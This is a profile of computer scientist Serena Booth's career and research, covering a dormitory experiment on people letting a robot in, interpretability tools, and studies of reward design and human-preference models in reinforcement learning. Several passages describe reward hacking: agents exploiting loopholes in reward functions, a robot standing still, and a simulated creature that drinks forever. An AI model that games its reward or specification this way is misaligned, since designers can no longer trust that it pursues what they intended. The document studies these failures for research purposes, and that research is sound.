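# Serena Booth: career and research from Harvard and MIT to the US Senate and Brown University

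## Harvard, a study of trust in robots, and Google (to 2018)

Serena Booth is a computer scientist and an assistant professor at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. She studies how people tell AI systems and robots what to do, and how people judge whether the systems learned it. Between her doctorate and her professorship, she worked on AI policy in the US Senate for two years.

Booth earned a bachelor's degree from Harvard in 2016, then a master's (2020) and a doctorate (2023) from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to Researchers@Brown's *Serena Booth*. She worked at Google from 2016 to 2018, before starting at MIT. From 2023 to 2025 she advised the Senate Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs Committee as a fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. She also held a law and society fellowship at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in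 2025, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Serena Booth*. She joined Brown that autumn.

### Specifications, rewards and interpretability

Most of Booth's research concerns specifications, which are whatever people give an AI system to say what it should do. In *Serena Booth*, a profile by CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that supports her work, she mentions mathematical instructions, preferences over a system's outputs and corrections to its behaviour. Other safety researchers use the word similarly. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a chapter on building trustworthy systems that starts with specification, which it equates with defining the system's purpose. The chapter then covers design, followed by checks on whether the system works as specified.

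Clear instructions are hard to write even for a narrow job. In Brown CS's *Serena Booth Receives An NSF CAREER Award For Inferring AI Specifications* (2026), Booth says this is because the people who write them reason with limited information and make common cognitive mistakes.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the specification is a reward function, a rule that assigns numerical rewards to what the system does. Over many attempts, the system learns to behave in whatever way collects the most reward over time. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a room within a minute, and gives it 100 points for arriving, subtracts 1 point for every second and subtracts 500 for a spill. A clumsy robot that spills half the time will lose far more by trying than by standing still for the whole minute, so it learns to stand still.

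For many tasks, such as judging which chatbot answer is more helpful, nobody can write down a good rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preferences instead. People choose the output they prefer from each pair, a program works out a reward function that fits their choices, and the system trains on that function. Booth deals with both written reward functions and human preferences. In the abstract of her UC San Diego talk *Building Human-AI Alignment* (2024), she pairs RL with reward functions written by experts, and RLHF with preferences from non-experts.

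After writing a specification, people still have to find out what the system learned from it. One way is to use interpretability methods, which help people understand what an AI system or robot does and why. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute (*Serena Booth*), Booth asks how a person can know that the system has learned "the intended interpretation of the specification".

### Disney Research and Harvard

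Booth's first research job was at Disney Research, during a gap year between high school and college. Her team designed measures to encourage guests at Disney's Paris and Orlando theme park hotels to reuse their towels, then studied whether guests changed their habits. In a 2024 profile by Brown University's computer science department, Booth said the job taught her how hard people are to study, because the experiments take intricate design and the data are always noisy. She still considers behavioural research a major part of how she works.

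At Harvard, Booth chose computer science over the other sciences because of the mentorship she found there. One course, Privacy and Technology, taught by the computer scientist Jim Waldo, pushed her to think differently about people and their machines. She drew on ideas from the course in her senior thesis, according to the *Alumni profile* from SEAS, Harvard's engineering school. In the thesis, *Piggybacking Robots* (2016), Booth tested whether students would let an unknown robot into their dormitory. Radhika Nagpal, a Harvard roboticist, advised the thesis, which won the Hoopes Prize, a Harvard award for undergraduate research.

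### The robot at the dormitory door

The thesis became a conference paper the following year. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth et al., 2017) presented the experiment at HRI, the main conference on human-robot interaction. Booth's co-authors were James Tompkin, Hanspeter Pfister, Waldo, Krzysztof Gajos and Nagpal.

In building security, piggybacking means following an authorised person through a locked door with that person's consent. Booth and colleagues cite a government report from around 1999 in which undercover agents got into restricted airport areas behind employees in 71 of 75 attempts. They knew of no research on whether a robot could do the same, but an earlier experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues gave reason to think it might. All 26 participants in that experiment followed an "emergency guide" robot during a simulated evacuation, including some who had already watched it take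 an obviously roundabout route.

Booth and colleagues called the danger overtrust, which they described as an unfounded belief that the other party will not act deceptively or put the believer at risk. Researchers disagree about whether to measure trust by what people report or by what they do, so the team did both. They counted every successful entry by the robot as a case of overtrust, and afterwards asked participants to rate their trust in autonomous systems from 1 to 5.

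The robot, named Gaia, was a TurtleBot, a knee-high research machine on wheels. Booth steered it from out of sight, watching and listening through its camera and microphone. When someone came up to the door, the robot asked in a synthetic voice, "Hello! Would you let me in?" It added a "please" if the person walked on. If asked a question, it could answer yes or no, give its name, or repeat the request. The door closed too fast for the robot to get through alone, so somebody had to hold it open or press the wheelchair button.

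Participants encountered one of three versions of the scene. In the first, the robot stood inside and asked to be let out. In the second, it stood outside and asked to be let in. In the third, it asked to be let in as a courier for Robot Grub, a food delivery start-up that Booth had invented, complete with a website. It carried a branded transparent case holding a box from a late-night cookie company that the students knew, though the cookies came from a grocery store.

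The team expected people to be more willing to help the robot leave a building than enter one, because of security, and more willing to help the courier than the plain robot. Signs at every entrance told residents not to let strangers follow them in. *If A Robot Offers You A Cookie…*, an excerpt from Weinersmith and Weinersmith's popular science book *Soonish*, quotes Booth on three dangers that the students knew about. The robot could have been photographing them, as tourists did by pressing cameras to dormitory windows. It could have been stealing, and the university had emailed every student about thefts a week earlier. Or it could have been carrying a bomb, and Harvard had received several bomb threats.

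The experiment ran on evenings in March 2016 at two undergraduate houses, Quincy and Pforzheimer. It involved 108 people, with an average age of 21, in 72 trials. Forty-seven were alone, and the other 61 were in 25 groups of two to five.

| What the robot asked | Who met it | Trials | Helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To leave | Individuals | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| To leave | Groups | 1 | 1 |
| To enter, undisguised | Individuals | 16 | 3 (19%) |
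| To enter, undisguised | Groups | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| To enter, as a food courier | Individuals | 21 | 16 (76%) |
| To enter, as a food courier | Groups | 10 | 8 (80%) |

Two of the differences were statistically significant. Groups were more likely than individuals to let the robot in, with odds about 3.3 times as high (p = 0.024). The courier disguise raised the odds of entry almost sevenfold (p = 0.001). Nearly all of that increase came from individuals, since groups let the robot in at a high rate whatever it looked like. Many participants who met the plain robot said they could not work out what it was for, but nobody gave that reason when it carried cookies.

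As the team had predicted, people helped the robot leave more often than they helped it enter, 40% against 19%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.181). Booth and colleagues concluded that people were "as likely" to help the robot out as in. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimated odds ratio was 3.16, nearly as large as the one for groups, and it came from only 41 trials. An experiment that small could easily have missed a real effect of security worries.

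The result that Booth had least expected concerned bombs. In 15 of the 72 trials somebody mentioned that the robot might be one, either at the door or in the interview afterwards. In 13 of those 15 the robot got its help anyway, from 7 of 8 individuals and 6 of 7 groups. Among participants who never mentioned a bomb the rate was 51%. Booth and colleagues call this a trend, since it falls short of significance (p = 0.078), and they suggest diffusion of responsibility as an explanation: in a building with its own guards and staff, people may assume that someone else will deal with the problem. The interviews may have contributed too. In their account of the method, the researchers asked helpers what concerns they had had, and asked refusers why they had refused. A refuser could easily answer that without bringing up a bomb. (Elsewhere in the paper they write that everyone had the chance to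 voice such fears.)

The experiment counted opening the door as overtrust, whatever the person believed. But someone who thinks a robot may be a bomb does not believe it is harmless, and so does not overtrust it by the paper's own definition. One student told the interviewers that she had let the robot in purely to get a video for Snapchat. Others may have been polite, or curious about something they had never seen before, and Booth and colleagues raise both possibilities. The experiment is therefore a better measure of compliance than of overtrust. That may be enough for security purposes, because a person who holds the door open out of politeness still lets the robot in.

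People who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to have helped the robot (a correlation of 0.38, p = 0.005), which is some evidence that trust played a part. But they gave the ratings after meeting the robot, and helping it may have led them to report more trust. Participants who thought a person was steering the robot were not significantly more or less likely to help it, but they were more likely to talk to it. Of the 38 who suspected an operator, 23 spoke to the robot directly, compared with 16 of the 49 who thought it was acting by itself.

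Some reactions were hard to tabulate. One student froze, shouted for the security guard and ran to him. The guard knew about the study and let them both in. Another backed slowly away and used a different door, about 20 metres across the courtyard. Someone in one group asked the robot, "Do you have swipe?", meaning an access card. The robot repeated its request, and the group let it in. In a 2016 Harvard SEAS news article, *In automaton we trust*, Booth said she was troubled that only one participant in 108 had thought to ask, and worried that "we trust robots too much".

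The study's samples were small, and nearly everyone was a student or otherwise connected with one university. The team used a single model of robot, and people might have responded quite differently to one that looked different. A hidden person drove the robot, so the experiment tested how people treat a strange robot and cannot show what an autonomous one could do. News of the experiment spread quickly in two close-knit houses, partly over Snapchat. The researchers moved between the buildings to limit this and excluded about ten people who had already heard about it.

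A bigger gap, to my mind at least as important as the sample size, would be the missing human stranger.

The study had no comparison in which a person without a card asked the same question at the same doors, with and without cookies. Booth and colleagues note that such a comparison could show whether groups treat a robot as they would a person. Without it, the high rates may reflect how students treat anyone at the door, and the airport figures suggest that people are easily let through.

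A later experiment in Belgium also suggests that posing as a delivery robot helps a robot get into a building. In *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020) placed a Pepper, a humanoid robot with a face and arms, at a secured entrance in Ghent, where staff had strict instructions to let nobody in. Staff let the robot through in 40% of about 20 encounters, and in all of about a dozen encounters when it was delivering pizza. Larger groups were again more willing to let it in. Wolfert and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and their samples are even smaller than Harvard's, but they tested a different robot in a workplace.

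The dormitory study drew a good deal of press and remains one of Booth's best-known works. It had asked whether people trusted a machine, and it led her to ask what they would need to know to decide that sensibly. That question led her to interpretability, which she took up at MIT.

### Google

First, though, she spent two years at Google, working on search and augmented reality. Her title was associate product manager, according to *Serena Booth*, a biography from Rising Stars in EECS, a programme for early-career researchers.

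Small policy questions began to bother Booth, such as whether Google should give people the wrong answer if they expect it. In her example, parents filed bug reports because the search results for "dinosaurs" left out the pterodactyl, which is a pterosaur and not a dinosaur. Booth told Brown CS that this case hardly matters, but that the wider question of how people get information soon becomes difficult and needs policy as well as engineering.

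Google's size worried Booth more. She told Harvard SEAS that she had been concerned about how much power the company had and about her own responsibility as an employee. She wanted "to think about how to manage that kind of power", not only take part in it. A doctorate had always appealed to her, and in 2018 she left for MIT.

In 2024, Brown CS asked Booth what had changed since the robot paper, and she replied that thinking about trust in robots and AI was "still just as hard and unsolved". People in her field often call for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can do. Her research was still guided by the questions of how to achieve this and how much control people should keep when they work with AI.

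## The doctorate at MIT: helping people understand robots and neural networks (2018 to 2023)

At MIT, Booth joined the Interactive Robotics Group, part of the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Julie Shah, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics, leads the group and advised Booth's doctorate. Booth told Harvard SEAS that she wanted to give people "the information they need to make an informed decision" about trusting a machine. She worked on providing that information through written accounts of the machine's rules, examples of its behaviour, and pictures marking which parts of an image it relied on.

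### Explanations written as logical statements

In 2017 Shah and Bradley Hayes had built a system that put a robot's rules into sentences. A robot inspecting parts might explain that it looks in the middle when the stock feed is off, or when the feed is on and it has not detected a part and it is looking high. Logicians call this structure disjunctive normal form (DNF), a list of alternatives joined by "or", each made of conditions joined by "and". Many researchers assumed that people find DNF the easiest form to read.

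In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2019), Booth, Muise and Shah tested that assumption. They simulated agents that drove on a highway, sorted emergency patients by urgency, or played chopsticks, a hand game. They then translated each agent's rules into several logical forms. Each of 25 participants answered 60 questions. For each question, they read an explanation and a situation, then decided whether the agent would take a certain action. The researchers made some agents behave badly so that participants could not answer from common sense.

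DNF made no significant difference to accuracy, speed or confidence. Participants were right 92.6% of the time and took 32.5 seconds per question on average. The subject matter had much clearer effects on all three measures. Seventeen participants named chopsticks as the hardest subject. The size of a statement affected speed and confidence but not accuracy.

The team had expected "none of" to cause no trouble, since English already has the word "nor", but in interviews 23 of the 25 participants called it particularly hard. Statements that negated whole groups of conditions also affected accuracy (p = 0.046), but the interviews are better evidence. The team tested six properties of logical form against three measures, and about one of those eighteen tests should be significant by chance. Three were significant, all with p-values of at least 0.025.

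The result for DNF also has limits. Accuracy was above 92%, which left little room for any form to do better than the others. The team had also dropped two forms with very long statements, because people in the pilot studies were unwilling to engage with them. So the study suggests that the choice of form matters little when statements are fairly short. Later that year, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that some kinds of complexity matter more than others, and that this pattern held across tasks and subjects.

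### Bayes-TrEx: examples made to order

Few neural networks have rules that anyone can write out in a sentence. People usually check an image classifier on a test set, a collection of images held back from training. But a test set may contain very few of the cases a user most wants to see, such as images for which the classifier gives two labels similar probabilities. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) presented a tool that generates such cases. Booth and her labmate Yilun Zhou were equal first authors, and Ankit Shah and Julie Shah were co-authors.

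The user first specifies a behaviour as the probabilities that the classifier should give. To find ambiguous images for a classifier that tells corgis from loaves of bread, the user would set a target of 50% each. Bayes-TrEx also needs a model of the data, a probability distribution p(x) for how likely each image x is to occur. Without it, someone could reach the target by altering the pixels of any picture, but the result might not look like anything that exists.

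Ideally the tool would sample only images that hit the target exactly. Almost none do, and a search that scores every near miss as zero has nothing to guide it. So Booth and colleagues widened the target and sampled from this distribution:

p(x | u = u\*) ∝ p(x) · p(u = u\* | x), where uᵢ ~ N(f(x)ᵢ, σ²)

Here f(x) is the classifier's output, u is a copy of that output with random noise added, and u\* is the target. The first factor gives more weight to images that are likely to occur, and the second to images whose classifier output is close to the target. The team set σ, the size of the noise, at 0.05. If the target is 100% confidence in one label, an image with 90% confidence gets about a seventh of the weight of an equally likely image with 100% confidence, and an image with 80% gets about one three-thousandth.

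The tool draws the samples using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique in Bayesian statistics. It starts from one image, proposes a change, and accepts or rejects it based on how it affects the formula's value. After many steps, it has visited images roughly in proportion to their probability under the formula. The user then compares the classifier's answers on these images with what they expected.

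One test used CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple solids. The team used the tool to look for scenes without spheres in which the classifier confidently predicted one. It produced a scene of cubes and cylinders, and the classifier gave a 97.1% probability that the scene contained one sphere. A saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most, pointed to a small red cylinder. When the team removed that cylinder, the probability fell to 0.1%.

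The team found only 12 ambiguous images among 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, covering 10 pairs of digits, while Bayes-TrEx found examples for 38 of the 45 possible pairs. The classifier also appeared to make 84 high-confidence errors on the test set, but 60 of those images were mislabeled and the classifier had identified them correctly.

The usefulness of these examples depends on the model of the data. For CLEVR, the team could write this model by hand, because a list of objects and positions defines each scene. For handwriting, they had to train a second neural network to produce plausible digits. The 38 pairs came from a type of network that produces blurry digits. With a type that produces sharper, more realistic digits, the team hardly ever found an ambiguous example.

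Booth and colleagues checked whether the sampling was at fault. They deliberately trained a classifier to be ambiguous, and the tool then found examples for all ten pairs they tried, even with the sharp digits. They concluded that the original classifier was rarely uncertain about realistic images. The check was sound, but it also weakens the comparison with the test set, which may have contained few ambiguous digits because the classifier is seldom uncertain about real ones. Some of the 38 pairs may reflect blur more than handwriting.

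The method also worked only with data models that describe each image by a fairly short list of numbers. Booth and colleagues saw a risk that users who found no bad examples would trust a classifier too much, although a failed search does not prove that the classifier has no faults.

### RoCUS: the same idea for robots

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, carried the method over to robot controllers, the programs that decide how a robot moves. Zhou was first author and Booth second. Instead of images, RoCUS samples tasks, such as a layout of obstacles, together with the paths the robot takes. Instead of a label, the user names a physical behaviour, such as jerky motion or passing close to obstacles. The distribution has the same structure:

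p(t, τ | b̂ = b\*) ∝ p(b̂ = b\* | t, τ) · p(τ | t) · π(t)

In this version, t is the task, τ the path, b̂ the behaviour with noise added and b\* the target. The last factor, π(t), is how likely the task is to come up where the robot will work. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that swerves badly when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles an hour. If the car will only drive in New York City, its developers would learn more from a milder swerve at low speed when a pedestrian steps out.

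In one simulation, a robot had learned to cross a field of obstacles by imitating example paths. The samples showed that it mostly went around on the left and stayed very close to the obstacles. The researchers traced this closeness to the example paths, which they had smoothed to cut tightly around corners.

In a second simulation, a seven-jointed arm mounted on a table had to reach under a T-shaped divider for targets on either side. One controller often failed, so Zhou and colleagues sampled its most successful attempts and found that every target was on the left. They inferred that parts of the arm were getting stuck on the divider when it reached right, so they made the controller steer wider around the divider. Performance improved greatly and the imbalance disappeared. This repair is the best evidence that the approach is useful, but in both papers the people who drew lessons from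 the examples were the researchers who had built the tools.

### Do explanations point to the right features?

In the CLEVR scene, the team could check the saliency map by removing the cylinder. Explanations are usually hard to check because nobody knows in advance what the network relied on. For example, if a cancer centre stamps the time on its X-rays and a general hospital does not, a network might learn to predict cancer from the stamp. Doctors would look to a saliency map to reveal this, and if the map missed the stamp, they might approve a useless network.

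In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues built a test with a known answer for feature attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input mattered. Saliency maps are one such method. Zhou was again first author and Booth second, with Marco Tulio Ribeiro of Microsoft Research and Shah as co-authors. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022.

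The team took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that the bird no longer predicted the label. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark or a blur, only to images with one of the two labels. A network could do well only by using the artefact. Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 scored above 95%, and for those, nearly all the attribution should have fallen inside the altered area.

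None of the five saliency methods did this consistently. When the altered area covered 40% of the image, the best method, SHAP, placed an average of 69% of its attribution there, compared with the 40% expected from a random map. The methods also tended to do worse when the network was relying on the absence of a watermark, so they could easily mislead people about why the network had given a negative answer.

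A second experiment used beer reviews. Zhou and colleagues again assigned labels at random, then replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The network reached 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. A network's attention weights set how strongly each word counts in its internal summary of a text, and researchers often treat them as a sign of which words mattered. Here the articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

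Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from that selection alone, did much better. Nearly all of them picked out the articles almost perfectly. But when the team added other articles that had no connection with the label, the models sometimes selected those too.

Zhou and colleagues accept that each saliency-map method correctly computes a definite mathematical quantity, such as how sensitive the output is to a small change in a pixel. But they say that somebody has to justify reading that quantity as importance, which is how people use it. Because their artefacts were artificial, the experiments cannot show how often the methods fail on real data. Still, it is hard to rely on a method to find hidden flaws when it misses planted ones. They advised testing a method first by training a network that must use a known feature and checking whether the method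 finds it.

Later papers, including *AttributionLab* (2023), continued the work on such controlled tests. *AttributionLab* also argues that looking at the maps can still help with debugging, even though people tend to approve maps that match their own expectations.

### How people learn what a robot does

Accurate examples may still teach people little if they come in a confusing order. Booth worked on this problem with Elena Glassman, a Harvard computer scientist who was the project's primary adviser, according to MIT News' *How to help humans understand robots*. *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, the resulting paper, compared 35 earlier works with two theories of how people learn concepts. Booth was first author, with Sharma and other colleagues, and the paper appeared at the HRI conference in 2022.

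According to Analogical Transfer Theory, people understand new things by comparing them with familiar ones. If a delivery robot looks like a car, pedestrians will expect it to move like one and will be surprised when its wheels let it slide sideways. According to Variation Theory, a person should first watch the robot repeat a task in one setting, then see different behaviors in that setting, then one behavior in several settings, and finally everything varying at once.

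None of the 35 works followed the whole sequence, though all of them unintentionally used parts of the theories. Booth and colleagues also criticised some systems that learn from human preferences. These systems ask people to choose between two clips of behaviour that start and end in different situations, which makes the clips needlessly hard to compare.

Booth told MIT News that people also need to see negative examples "to understand what the robot is not", and that researchers rarely show them. Experiments in education support both theories, but the review did not test whether following them improves people's understanding of robots. Booth planned to test this by rebuilding some of the earlier experiments.

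Researchers still pay less attention to how people give feedback than to the algorithms that learn from it. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) says researchers often treat the user interface as an implementation detail, and proposes a framework for studying its effects.

### Policy and ethics at MIT

Booth also taught an undergraduate ethics class over several summers. She was interested in algorithms that make important decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a bank loan. She spent two years as a Socially Responsible Computing Scholar at MIT, and told Brown CS that she was proud of it. She said that anyone who thinks about people and computers together soon starts to consider "everything that can go wrong".

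Booth also joined the MIT Science Policy Initiative, which takes students to Congress to gain experience of science advocacy. When Harvard SEAS profiled her, she was about to start a year as the group's president. She already hoped to become a professor who also helped regulators understand robots and AI. In the same profile, she said robotics had so far created worse jobs, such as picking up and putting down objects all day while an AI system monitors the worker's speed. She wanted to push the field in a different direction.

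### The thesis

MIT issued Booth's thesis, *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment: Specify, Inspect, Model, and Revise*, in February 2024, though Brown dates the doctorate to 2023. Booth argues that what AI systems learn should match their designers' intentions, and that this requires people to be able to easily write a specification, inspect what the system learned from it, form a correct mental model of the system, and revise the specification where it went wrong.

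The part on inspection comes from Bayes-TrEx and RoCUS, the part on mental models from the work with Glassman, and the part on specification from a study of the mistakes experts make when they write reward functions. Revision is the least developed of the four parts, and Booth ends the thesis by speculating about how the other three could support it.

She had described the gap a year earlier in *Aligning Robot Behaviors with Human Intents by Exposing Learned Behaviors* (2023), a short paper on her doctoral research. In it she calls alignment the result of "iterative design and ample testing". She leaves open how to combine her methods so that people write better specifications with each attempt, and how a robot could work out what a person meant from a specification that contains mistakes.

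## Reward functions and human preferences: the work with Knox, Stone and Niekum (2021 to 2025)

The study of reward functions in Booth's thesis came from a collaboration outside MIT. On the paper, she lists Bosch, the German engineering company, and the University of Texas at Austin before MIT. W. Bradley Knox and Alessandro Allievi also list Bosch and Texas. The other authors were Peter Stone of Texas and Sony AI, Scott Niekum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Shah.

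In 2021, Knox, Allievi, Stone and two colleagues surveyed publications on RL for autonomous driving, all of which reported designing the reward function by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), by Booth, Knox and colleagues, investigated how this practice affects the results.

### Return and the task metric

One attempt at a task produces a trajectory, τ, which is the sequence of situations and actions from start to finish. An RL system learns to maximise the discounted return of its trajectories, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

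G(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward function, sₜ is the situation at step t and aₜ is the action. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value, and at 0.5 it keeps about 0.1%.

The task metric, M(τ), is the score that people care about. In their standard textbook on RL, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. Following this advice would make the reward function a copy of the task metric. But many metrics are 1 for success and 0 for everything else, so a system that rarely succeeds has little to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping, and adjust the numbers until training goes well. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had refined their latest reward function by trial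 and error, and seven had caught the system exploiting a loophole in that function.

### Hungry Thirsty

The team ran its experiments in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent (the simulated creature that learns) has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

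A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table gives the task metric in that form, next to the numbers that P25, a participant in the study's second half, submitted.

| State | Task metric | P25's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | -1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | -0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

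An agent that maximises P25's rewards goes to the water and drinks forever, even though the rewards look sensible. They are highest when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and lowest when it is both, and P25 reasoned that quenching thirst matters more than satisfying hunger.

An illustrative calculation, ignoring discounting, shows why. At the water, the agent collects 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller grid, and thirst returns after ten steps, which is the average. The agent earns 2.7 on the way there and 1 for a single meal, then loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. Its total is -5.3 over 19 steps, compared with 5.7 for staying at the water. The trip would earn more than staying only if the agent ate about 17 times in a row before getting thirsty, which would happen on roughly 6% of trips. The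 task metric gives 1 for each meal and nothing for staying at the water.

P25 had ranked the states by how good each is at a single moment, but RL adds up rewards over time. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants reasoned as P25 did, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Another participant, P23, noticed the problem, remarking that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", but still submitted a function that gave 0.5 for that state. The function failed when the food and water were far apart.

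### How often experts got it wrong

The study had 30 participants from four US research universities, all of whom had used RL in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. The first 12 struggled with a 6×6 grid, so the team gave the other 18 a 4×4 grid.

The team checked each submitted function by computing the best behaviour under it and comparing that with the best behaviour under the task metric. Of the 30 functions, 25 (83%) passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners. Only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of participants had submitted a function that failed in the hardest layout. All but one had shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could have learned from the task metric alone.

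Booth and colleagues also tested for overfitting. A reward function is overfitted if it beats some alternative with the algorithm and settings its designer tried, but loses to that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings. In the paper's introduction, the team reports that 68% of experts overfitted. This was 15 of the 22 people the team could assess, who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout. Those 15 were half of all 30 participants.

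The test was also fairly lenient. The team counted a participant as overfitting if any function they had discarded beat their final choice by 20,000 points with any one of three algorithms. Over 5,000 episodes, that averages four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted. Neither test used the algorithm and settings that the participant had submitted, so some of these people may have picked a poor function rather than overfitted. But some of the gaps were large. With one algorithm, the function that participant P20 chose scored 1,031, while one they had discarded scored 138,092.

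### Do good reward functions stay good?

The team also measured overfitting without human designers. They took 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, trained ten agents on each, and ranked the functions by the task metric. Then they changed one setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12 when they changed the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts what the agent has learned). They tested changes of algorithm on 107 functions written by the participants, and tau ranged from -0.08 to 0.25.

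Some reward functions depended heavily on the settings. One averaged about 13,000 points across 1,000 further training runs at a discount factor of 0.99, and about 94,000 across another 1,000 at 0.8. This matters for research as well as for products, since a new algorithm may appear to beat an old one only because its inventors tuned the reward function to it.

The correlations probably exaggerate how common this is, though, because averages of ten runs are noisy, and noise alone makes two rankings differ. In the 1,000-run follow-up, the function that had ranked first at a discount factor of 0.8 did clearly worse at that setting than [-0.05, -0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the winner at 0.99. The latter, which was also competitive at 0.5, is the task metric multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05. Because every episode lasts 200 steps, those changes do not affect which behaviour is best. So a function that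 followed the textbook's advice did well at all three discount factors, although it lost at the higher learning rate.

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the problem and another to help the algorithm learn, with the second treated as one of the algorithm's settings. They also see support for inverse reward design, a method that treats a written reward function only as evidence of what the designer wanted.

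These results come from one toy task. Of the 30 experts, 29 were students, and professional reward designers with more than an hour might do better. The task metric was also known exactly, which is rare outside the laboratory. Designers of real tasks may be unsure what counts as success, so their errors could be worse and would be harder to detect.

### What people's preferences mean

RLHF avoids asking anyone to write the numbers, but it needs a preference model, an assumption about how people choose between two pieces of behaviour. The usual assumption is that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. For segments σ₁ and σ₂:

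P(σ₁ preferred) = logistic(Σr(σ₁) − Σr(σ₂))

The logistic function turns any difference into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead. Booth was third author, after Knox and Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, who contributed equally. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is:

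regret(σ) = V\*(start) − [Σr(σ) + V\*(end)]

P(σ₁ preferred) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

V\* is the most reward anyone could still collect from a given situation. Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both partial returns are -2, so the usual model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. The regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model gives the first clip a 98% chance, which is surely closer to what people would choose.

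When outcomes depend partly on luck, Knox and colleagues measure regret by the quality of each decision, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad choice even if the ticket wins.

They also proved that unlimited preferences generated by regret contain enough information to recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the original, a guarantee that partial return lacks. In the vehicle example, raising every reward from -1 to +1 changes no preference between clips of equal length, because both totals rise by the same amount. But the vehicle then earns a point for every step, so it does best by avoiding its destination indefinitely.

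To test whether the regret or partial return model better fits real people's preferences, the team recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, taught them a delivery game and asked them to compare pairs of clips from it. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller costs that varied by road. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model best predicted choices held out from fitting, with an average error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing.

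The regret model predicts people's choices better than the partial return model, but neither predicts them well. The regret model typically gave about 57% probability to the choice a person made, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin toss. It also led to near-optimal driving more often when trained on small samples of preferences, though both models always achieved it with large samples. This comparison included a second batch of preferences that the team had collected solely to help the partial return model. Without that batch, partial return did worse than driving at random.

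The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely on tasks they know little about. It is also harder to compute, because V\* changes whenever the learned reward function does, and Knox and colleagues had to approximate V\*.

### Using the wrong model

Systems built on partial return work well, which is surprising if people judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, again including Booth, offered an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). The paper appeared at AAAI in 2024.

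Both preference models add up some quantity over the steps of a segment. If the preferences really come from regret, a program that assumes partial return will still find the quantity that fits them, but it will not be the reward. It will be the optimal advantage:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Q\* is the most reward obtainable after taking action a in situation s. The advantage is therefore 0 for the best action, and negative for any other action by the amount of reward it loses. An agent that treats the advantage as a reward function will still learn the right behaviour, and should learn it faster, because each immediate reward already reflects the long-term consequences, as in ideal reward shaping.

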